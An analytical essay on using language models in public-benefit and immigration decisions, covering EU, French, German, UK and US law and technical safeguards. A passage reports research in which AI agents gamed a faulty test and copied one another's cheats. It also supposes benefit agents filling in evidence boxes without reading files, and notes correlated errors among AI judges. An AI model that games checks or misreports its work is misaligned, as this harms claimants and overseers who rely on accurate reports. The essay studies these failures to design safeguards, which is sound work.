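The directive is an instruction to departments, not a statute, and it gives a refused applicant limited help in court. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man refused a work permit argued that Chinook, software that helps immigration officers process applications, had made the decision. Canada's Federal Court accepted that an officer had made it and upheld the refusal. The court reviewed whether the decision was reasonable and fair, but did not measure how much the software had influenced it.

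The EU AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. Systems that help public authorities decide who gets essential benefits are high-risk, as are many used in asylum and policing. Developers will have to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Agencies will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The act does not specify how much time those people need, and an office with a backlog is most likely to fall short on time.

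These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027. The European Union postponed them by 16 months in July 2026 because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. European standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

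Older systems have longer to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a supplier lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt from the new duties while the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that starts using such a system in November 2027 could therefore go more than two and a half years without the new duties, unless an update to the model counts as a significant change in design.

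The act also exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision, including those that perform only a "preparatory task". A developer could argue that summarising an asylum interview is preparatory, but an omission in the summary could decide the claim, and a similar argument failed in SCHUFA. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as most models that assess a claimant's finances probably do.

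### Notice and explanation

People cannot ask how a model handled their file if they don't know one was used. France's Digital Republic Act requires agencies to disclose in any individual decision based on an algorithm that one was used, even if an official also took part. On request, the agency must explain how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, and which criteria it applied and how it weighted them. Public bodies with at least 50 staff must also publish the rules behind their main algorithms.

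These requirements suit a formula that gives five points for each child and three for a disability. A language model has no comparable list of points. An agency could disclose the prompt and the documents it supplied, but these would not show why the model accepted one hospital stay as a valid reason but not another.

French law is strictest when software makes a decision without an official taking part. Such a decision is void if the agency leaves out the notice that it used an algorithm. The agency also may not use sensitive data, such as health records, in these decisions or let software alone decide an administrative appeal. In 2018, France's Constitutional Council added that the agency must understand the system well enough to explain in detail how it handled the person's case. The Council also barred systems that can revise their own rules without human control. A language model whose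 settings stay fixed between updates might be allowed under that ban, but it is doubtful that an agency could explain in enough detail how any current language model handled a case.

People elsewhere in the EU have a right to an explanation under the GDPR when Article 22 applies. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's highest court ruled that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

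The AI Act also contains a right to an explanation of decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk AI system. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a start date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in the meantime.

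### Reasons written by a model

Most legal systems require agencies to give reasons for many decisions, particularly refusals. Reasons help the person affected decide whether to appeal and give a court something to check. Writing them also makes an official think about the case, and may reveal that the evidence does not support the planned decision. If a language model writes the reasons instead, the claimant can get a very clear letter, but no official has had that chance to notice a mistake.

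An official can adopt reasons that a model drafted, much as a judge can adopt a clerk's draft. If she has read Petra's file and agrees with the letter, the reasons are hers, and nobody needs to know how the model arrived at the wording. If nobody considered the case, the letter is only a plausible argument for the result. The two letters could be identical, so a court would need other evidence, such as the time the official spent on the file.

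This matters less when the decision is a calculation. Tomas earns more than the limit, so the law requires a refusal whatever happened inside the model, and a court can check the payslip. When an agency has discretion, the law usually requires it to weigh certain considerations, so a letter describing a weighing that never took place conceals a legal error. German law requires the reasons for a discretionary decision to show what the agency considered.

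Agencies may also ask a model to write reasons after the decision, for instance when a claimant appeals. American courts generally reject such reasons. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), they have judged an agency's action on the grounds it gave at the time and have not let its lawyers substitute better ones. English courts are cautious too. In *Ermakov* (1995), Westminster council told a homeless man that he could reasonably have stayed in his home in Greece. In court, an official said instead that the council had not believed his account of harassment. The Court of Appeal refused to let the council replace its reasons.

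German law is more lenient, allowing an agency to supply missing reasons until the last court that examines the facts has finished, though they should be the reasons that guided the decision. That condition becomes much more important with a language model, because an agency could generate a tailored defence for each of 500 appeals overnight. A statement saved before the refusal took effect is much better evidence of the agency's reasons than one generated afterwards, although even an early statement does not prove that anyone considered the case.

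### Regulations drafted by a model

The "arbitrary and capricious" standard, which the humanities grantees also invoked, applies to regulations too. The Supreme Court set out its modern form in *State Farm* (1983), a case about an agency's decision to drop a requirement that cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. An agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts support its choice. A court can set aside a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors that Congress did not intend, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The agency must also respond to significant public comments.

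This standard does not forbid drafting with a model. Whether Gemini or a person wrote a regulation, it could fail if officials hadn't examined the evidence. Suppose 20,000 people comment on a proposed pipeline valve, and one engineer reports that it jams below −20°C. A model sorts the comments into 40 themes and puts hers under "general safety concerns", and the final rule never mentions the cold. A court could strike down the rule for failing to respond to her comment, even if it didn't know that a model had read the comments.

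Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) suggests that agencies should avoid using a model where checking its output takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check whether a model has described one precedent correctly, but checking its claim that a rule is consistent with *every* relevant precedent means doing the research again. Summaries of public comments may also take as much effort to check as to write, although an agency could try the model on comments from past rules and compare the results with its own earlier analysis. Ascher offers this advice as good policy, not as a rule that courts would enforce.

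A challenger who suspects that officials merely signed a draft also faces difficulty proving it, because courts normally do not question officials about how they reached a decision, under a line of cases named after *Morgan* (1941). Courts make exceptions where there is strong evidence of bad faith. In 2019, the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. The humanities grants case also produced unusually full evidence of how officials decided, but the judge did not decide the arbitrary-and-capricious claim. It is therefore still uncertain how much unchecked model drafting a court would tolerate.

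### A refusal signed in eight seconds

Suppose Dana applies for housing benefit. Her bank statement shows a deposit of 3,000, and she writes on the form that it is a loan from her sister. The benefit's rules do not count loans as income, but a language model counts the deposit anyway and recommends refusal. A clerk approves the recommendation eight seconds after opening it. The refusal letter cites the income limit and does not mention the model.

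In Germany the refusal would probably be unlawful whether or not a court counted the clerk's approval as human involvement. If eight seconds is too short to count, the decision is fully automated. That is allowed only when there is no reason for an official to handle the case, and Dana's note about the loan was such a reason. If the approval does count, the agency still had to investigate the facts, and it ignored an explanation that could have changed the result.

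A French agency would break the law by leaving out the notice about the algorithm. If the decision counts as fully automated, the omission makes it void, and the agency would also have to be able to explain how the model processed Dana's case. If the clerk's eight-second approval makes the decision only partly automated, the omission alone does not void the refusal.

In the UK, eight seconds of human involvement would be unlikely to count as meaningful, so this would be a machine-only decision. The act allows such decisions, but the agency failed to tell Dana that the decision was automated or offer her human intervention. If its letter had done both, the automation could have been lawful even though the refusal was wrong. Dana would then have had to ask for a person to look at the loan, or appeal.

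So an agency that relies on a nominal reviewer may avoid the rules on automation but still have the older duties to consider the evidence and get the law right. Those duties help only people who challenge a refusal. Dana has a good chance of proving that she took out a loan, but she may never learn that the review took eight seconds.

### The loophole at Homeland Security

Critics allege that the US Department of Homeland Security avoids stricter rules on a large scale by using human reviewers. Under the federal memorandum M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees that decision. Agencies must then assess the likely impact, train staff and offer people a way to appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The memorandum presumes that certain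 uses are high-impact, but agencies can decide otherwise.

FedScoop reports that DHS listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and decided that another 46, which were presumed high-impact, were not. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) argues that the department avoids the safeguards by pointing to the people who review the output. The article is an opinion piece, and Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal organisation critical of the administration.

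The department says its officers do not rely on these outputs as a principal basis for their actions. According to FedScoop, it describes a visa database tool as an advanced search function. Its border surveillance towers use image recognition, and Froude quotes its explanation that the AI "merely alerts" agents when it recognises something. Another tool, described in DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, uses generative AI to extract addresses from warrants and criminal records for deportation officers. DHS does not make this argument for all its AI tools. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the department classed 35 law enforcement uses as high-impact.

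The department's case is fairly good for extracting an address, if an officer checks it against the warrant before knocking on a door. The case is weaker for the towers, because border agents cannot watch the whole border and the alerts help determine where they go and whom they stop. An agent who responds to an alert may see that it was right, but no one reviews the people and places that the system did not flag.

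Just Security interprets "a principal basis" in an earlier memorandum as an important factor that need not be the main one. On that reading, AI can be high-impact even when a person makes the final decision. This is more convincing than Froude's suggestion that an output becomes part of the basis for a decision because people can't forget it once they have seen it. Froude goes too far, since the same is true of a colleague's tip, and the word "principal" would mean nothing if any influence were enough.

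This test is similar to asking whether a lender draws strongly on a credit score. The main difference is that DHS classifies its own systems, whereas a court decided that SCHUFA's scores were covered. A critic quoted by FedScoop complained that downgraded systems come with less documentation, so outsiders have little to check.

DHS could make its position more convincing by publishing how many extracted addresses its officers checked against the source and how many they corrected. If they corrected none, the department would need to recheck a random sample to find out whether the tool was accurate or the review was only a formality.

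### Delay and worse human decisions

The best objection to these rules is that they protect human decisions regardless of their quality. Suppose officers wrongly refuse 10% of eligible claimants and take six weeks, while a model wrongly refuses 5% and takes a day. Requiring an officer to decide would wrongly deny benefits to five more of every hundred eligible claimants and make the rest wait six weeks instead of a day. The officers would not have to pass any test that the model had passed, and agencies do not assess the impact on fundamental rights before hiring officers. This concern is not just hypothetical, because existing benefit systems have high error rates.

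Applying the same limits to approvals and refusals adds to the cost. Article 22 can restrict an automatic grant as well as an automatic refusal, because both have legal effects. A statute could allow automatic approvals, with random checks for overpayments, and require an officer only for possible refusals.

Giving people notice and access to an explanation also costs much less than having an officer decide the case again. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument against a general requirement for human decisions than against telling Dana that a model was involved.

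None of the seven rules sets a maximum share of wrong refusals, for officers or for models. A legislature that mainly cared about accuracy could require agencies to test officers and models on the same sample of claims, and allow automation where the model did better. That would work for Tomas's earnings and Dana's loan, but for Petra's late claim the legislature would first have to define what counts as a good reason.

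## Trials of technical and procedural safeguards

If a legislature capped wrong refusals, the agency would have to get below the cap and prove that it had. Several safeguards could help, but most of the evidence for them comes from prepared test cases, not from working benefit offices. That evidence is more useful for learning how a safeguard fails than for estimating how many claimants it would protect.

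### Answers tied to source passages

One way to reduce confabulation is to make a model answer only from chosen documents and cite the passage behind each statement. The UK's Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat this way to answer questions from the guidance on the government's website. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes a system that first splits the guidance into sections and keeps their headings. When someone asks a question, the system identifies the type of request, searches for sections with a similar meaning, and favours current and authoritative ones. The model writes an answer from those sections and cites them, or gives a partial answer if they don't cover the whole question. Separate filters check the question beforehand and the answer afterwards.

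More than 10,000 people asked GOV.UK Chat 26,000 questions in two public pilots. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the chatbot's latest accuracy as 90%, up from 76% in the earliest test, and says it answers 88% of the questions within its scope. The underlying models also improved over that period, so the citations can't account for all of the improvement. Many of the answers that assessors marked as inaccurate answered only part of the question.

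An incomplete answer can be as harmful as a false one. LITRG, a British group that gives tax guidance to people on low incomes, asked the chatbot whether someone who gave their sister a house would owe capital gains tax. The chatbot said no. It did not mention that tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may well owe tax.

*CIVI* (2026) tested ten leading models with web search on questions about government information and traced 72.1% of their failures to retrieval. A model can also find the right page but cite it for a claim it doesn't support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a test in which 78% to 94% of citations supported the claim, depending on the system. Even at 94%, a letter with ten citations would have a 46% chance of containing at least one bad citation, if the errors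 were independent (1 − 0.94¹⁰). *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026) attributes such errors to systems that write the answer first and add citations afterwards.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that readers may not notice when a cited source doesn't support a claim, because a working link to a relevant page looks convincing. An agency could require the model to quote the exact passage and use ordinary software to confirm that the quotation appears in the document. This would catch invented quotations but not misunderstood ones.

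Citations would not have put the discharge letter into Petra's summary either. A better design would give the model a fixed list of questions that follow from the rule, such as "Where was the claimant between losing the job and claiming?", and require a page number or "nothing found" for each. "Nothing found" would at least show an officer where to look. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* offers some support for this design. In its experiments with models from 2024, the models did better when researchers asked about each eligibility condition separately than when they asked for all of them at once.

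### Coded rules that make the decision

An agency can also limit the model to extracting the facts from the file and have ordinary software apply the rule. In Petra's case, the model would supply two dates and her earnings, and the software would count the 60 days. If the agency published the code, a welfare lawyer could check it once on behalf of every claimant.

In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested language models combined with logic programs on 100 invented tax cases. Experts had already translated a simplified version of the relevant sections of US tax law into code.

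| How GPT-5 handled the cases | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Calculated it twice and answered only if the results agreed | 73 | 9 | 18 |
| Extracted the facts for the coded rules | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| Extracted the facts twice and answered only if the results agreed | 84 | 6 | 10 |

The model made fewer errors and answered more cases correctly with coded rules. Some of the improvement may come from the five similar solved cases it received as examples. The remaining errors came from wrong facts, since the experts' code solves every case if the facts are right. An agency that codes its rules therefore still has to check the facts the model took from the file.

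Writing the code by hand is expensive. The US tax agency spent $16 million and more than two years on its free filing software, according to Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*. They had models write the code from official tax forms and instructions, then correct it by running it on worked examples. On returns that accountants had prepared separately, GPT-6 got 38% completely right by itself and 66% with web search. The code it wrote got all of them right. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 40%, or 64% with search, to as much as 95%. (The percentages suggest that the sets of returns with and without code differed slightly, but not by enough to explain such a large gap.)

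A mistake in the code affects everyone it applies to. GPT-5.5's program miscalculated one line of the 2024 form, the refund, so it failed on every return with a refund. Han and colleagues compared 50 calculations in Claude Opus 5.5's program with a human-written version and found seven differences. Six were the model's errors, and the seventh was a human error that gave some widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions. A program with a perfect score could still make errors in rare cases, because the test returns exercised only about 73% of the branches in the code.

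The larger limitation is that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code, as Australian commentators cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) point out. A programmer could define "good reason" as at least 30 days in hospital, and the software would apply that definition to everyone. But the legislature chose a vaguer standard, which the programmer has no authority to replace. Publishing the code would at least let people see the substitution. As of early 2025, Digital Government Hub knew of no US government agency that had released its eligibility code as open source.

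### Referring uncertain cases to an official

Suppose an agency's model has high confidence in its decisions on 80,000 of 100,000 claims, and 1% of those decisions are wrong. It has low confidence on the other 20,000, and 15% of those are wrong. If the model decides every claim, it makes 800 + 3,000 = 3,800 errors. If the agency instead refers the low-confidence claims to officials, who get 5% of them wrong, the total falls to 800 + 1,000 = 1,800.

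*GLiDE* (2026) gives the standard measures for such a policy. Coverage is the share of cases that the software decides, here 80%. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases, here 1%. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both. The agency can apply the threshold with separate software. This is safer than stating it in the prompt, where Wang and colleagues found that models often fail to follow it.

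The benefit depends on whether the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. In each row below, the model makes 3,800 errors and is confident about the same number of claims, and only the distribution of the errors changes.

| Quality of the model's confidence | Error rate when confident | Error rate when unsure | Errors if the model decides everything | Errors if officials decide the unsure claims and get 5% wrong |
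|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1% | 15% | 3,800 | 1,800 |
| Weak | 3% | 7% | 3,800 | 3,400 |
| Useless | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3,800 | 4,040 |

In the last row, the model's reported confidence on the 80,000 claims may still be 99%, although it gets only 96.2% of them right. Referral then takes up a lot of officials' time and slightly increases the number of errors. The gain in the first row could also disappear, because the claims that confuse a model are probably difficult for people too. If officials got 15% of them wrong, the total number of errors would be back to 3,800.

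At two minutes a page, reading 20,000 forty-page files takes about 26,700 hours, compared with 133,000 hours for all 100,000. This is a large saving, provided the agency gives its officials those 26,700 hours. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes measuring the accuracy of the model and the human review as one system, instead of assuming that a referred case is decided correctly.

An agency can set the threshold for automating cases using claims that experts have already checked. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error rate at each threshold, then picks the one that automates the most cases while keeping that estimate below a target. This gives a statistical guarantee on the error rate, but only as long as new claims resemble the checked ones. A recession or a change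 in the law could make last year's threshold unsafe.

Some systems use agreement between two runs as a sign of confidence. This worked fairly well for GPT-5 in the tax cases, where it cut errors from 24 to 9 but led to 18 referrals. It worked much less well for OpenAI's o3, which gave the same answer twice in 58 cases and was wrong in 17 of them.

None of these methods would reliably have caught the error in Petra's claim, because a model can be confident about a summary that leaves out the letter. A simple rule that sends every late claim to an official, however confident the model is, would have protected her better. Referring cases by type also helps with value judgements, because it keeps discretionary questions away from the model even when its answers are consistent.

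### Models that check one another

A second model can check the first one's output far more cheaply than an officer can. The check is useful to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both accept the same false statement:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

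Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false statements and their errors are independent, 1% of false statements are accepted by both. With a correlation of 0.3, that share rises to 3.7%.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. On average, a pair of models both accepted about 13% of the false claims. This fell to 9% when the researchers estimated the models' judgements from their internal activity instead of their written answers. The share fell because the estimates were more accurate, not because the errors were more independent. Choosing models from different families helped very little. With one method of reading the internal activity, this choice lowered the correlation between models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims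 both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

Stronger models may make this problem worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. Adding judges has limited value. Gorbett and colleagues cite a panel of nine leading models that provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even judges of two different kinds tended to be wrong about the same items.

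One inexpensive test is to ask a model separately about a statement and its opposite, such as "The file explains the delay" and "The file does not explain the delay". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the agency can find some errors without knowing the right answers. But if the agency compares two models and both accept only the false statement, the result looks the same as correct agreement.

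Giving the checker different information probably matters more than choosing one from a different company. A second model that reads only Petra's summary cannot find her letter, but one that receives all forty pages and has to list what the summary left out has a reasonable chance of finding it.

Models that work together can also copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking their instructions. When the shared record of teammates' work contained only honest attempts, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a cheat in the record that the system had accepted.

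An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but this did not fully stop cheating from spreading. Of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record, 59 went on to cheat, even though nearly all the cheats were labelled "rejected". Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat.

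All of Vaid's tasks involved programming, so the rates may not apply to benefit claims, but a similar problem is plausible there. For example, an agent might have to fill in a box headed "evidence considered" before it can close a claim, in software that accepts any text. If one agent writes a stock phrase without opening the file, others that see the closed claim may do the same. An agency could reduce this risk by keeping rejected work out of shared records and by testing agents in groups as well as alone.

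### Audit by random sample

An agency can check its error rate by having experts re-examine a random sample of decisions. If they check 300 and find no errors, the agency can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%, because a true rate of 1% would produce an error-free sample only about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). For any sample with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases checked gives the approximate upper limit.

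A sample of 300 from 100,000 claims is only 0.3%, the same share that Open Rights Group criticised in the UK's asylum checks. It is enough for this purpose if a computer picks the claims at random and the agency accepts the first result instead of drawing new samples until one has no errors. With one error in 300, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%.

The result applies to the whole caseload but not to every group within it. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 claimants were late because they were in hospital, and the model wrongly refused all of them. These errors would add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate, and a sample of 300 would include none of these claimants 55% of the time (0.998³⁰⁰). To set the same 1% limit for hospital claims, the agency would have to check about 300 of them, but there are only 200, so it should check them all.

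Auditors can miss errors too. If they catch only 60% of wrong decisions, finding no errors in a sample of 300 supports an upper limit of about 1.7% on the error rate, rather than 1%. For "good reason" decisions, an audit can only measure how often the model departs from a standard that someone else has set.

### Logs that let a decision be reconstructed

A useful log of Petra's refusal would contain the documents the model received, the prompt, the exact model version, the output, and what the officer opened or changed, with timestamps. A supervisor could then see that the discharge letter was in the file but not in the summary, and search for other claims with the same omission. The humanities grantees had to go to court to get comparable information.

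*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that each important claim needs a link to its evidence, and that a list of actions is not enough. A model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for such links because it may not describe what produced the answer. Jurayj and colleagues see an advantage in coded rules, since an auditor can follow the exact steps the program took.

Running the model again may not reproduce an old decision, given the unannounced changes that Simpson and colleagues found, so the agency should store the original output. It should also keep the log until the appeal deadline has passed and restrict access to it, since it will contain medical records and other private information.

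Logs can prevent errors only if someone reads them. The Government Digital Service found its chatbot's logs essential for spotting problems and improving the system. This is encouraging, but it is the experience of one development team. No trial seems to have compared wrong refusals in offices with and without detailed logs.

### Notice and fast appeal

Many legal systems already require agencies to give reasons and allow an appeal, but a decision letter can meet those requirements without helping anyone find a mistake. For example, Petra would have little idea what went wrong if the agency wrote only, "You claimed outside the time limit in section 12." She could tell that it had overlooked the discharge letter if it wrote, "We found nothing in your file that explains why you waited 60 days."

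Software could test such letters before the agency sends them. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025) used a model to translate California's food benefit rules into logic, then checked whether the reason given in a letter could justify the outcome. They tested the system on 50 appealed cases and a faulty version of each, made by reversing the outcome. It distinguished valid from faulty explanations about 98% of the time, but was less reliable at identifying which rule the faulty ones broke.

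This was a fairly easy test, because reversing the outcome creates an obvious contradiction, such as approving someone because their income is too high. The method also checks only the law, not the facts. Petra's refusal would pass, because a late claim without a good reason does justify a refusal. Only someone who knows about the hospital stay can point out that the premise is false.

In an appeal, a person needs to review the original file and any new evidence. The appeal also has to be quick, because a claimant with no income may not be able to wait several months. An agency could promise a decision within a week and pay the benefit in the meantime, accepting that it will not recover some of the money. In the GOV.UK Chat pilots, some users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, but the service did not yet offer this.

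Faster appeals have limited value if few people appeal. If 40% of wrongly refused claimants appeal and 90% of those win, appeals correct 36% of the wrong refusals, even if each appeal takes only a day. To find the rest, the agency has to audit refusals that nobody contested. Trials of fast appeals against automated benefit decisions seem to be lacking, so it is unclear how many more people would appeal if the process were easier.

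### Safeguards and the three risks

Most of these measures reduce factual errors. Fewer help with value judgements, and those that do mainly refer the judgement to a person or make it easier to see. Citing sources, keeping logs and passing audits do not make a decision legally binding, so an agency that adopts all seven safeguards still needs a law that allows it to use a language model to make these decisions.

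| Safeguard | Confabulation and omission | Value judgements | Democratic authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers tied to sources | Exposes many unsupported statements but few omissions | Little help | Confers none |
| Published coded rules | Prevent errors in applying a rule if the code is right, but not errors of fact | Make a chosen standard visible but cannot exercise discretion | Confer none, and the code must match the law |
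| Referral to an official | Helps if the model's confidence is informative | Helps if every discretionary case goes to an official | Confers none, but can return a case to someone who has it |
| Models checking models | Catches some errors but misses shared ones | Little help, since models may share the same values | Confers none |
| Logs | Help people find and correct errors afterwards | Can reveal which instructions and standards the agency used | Confer none, but help courts and legislatures investigate |
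| Random audit | Measures the overall error rate but can miss small groups | Measures departures from a standard that someone else has set | Confers none |
| Notice and fast appeal | Correct errors that claimants recognise and contest | Let a person reconsider the judgement | Confer none, but give the claimant someone to hold to account |
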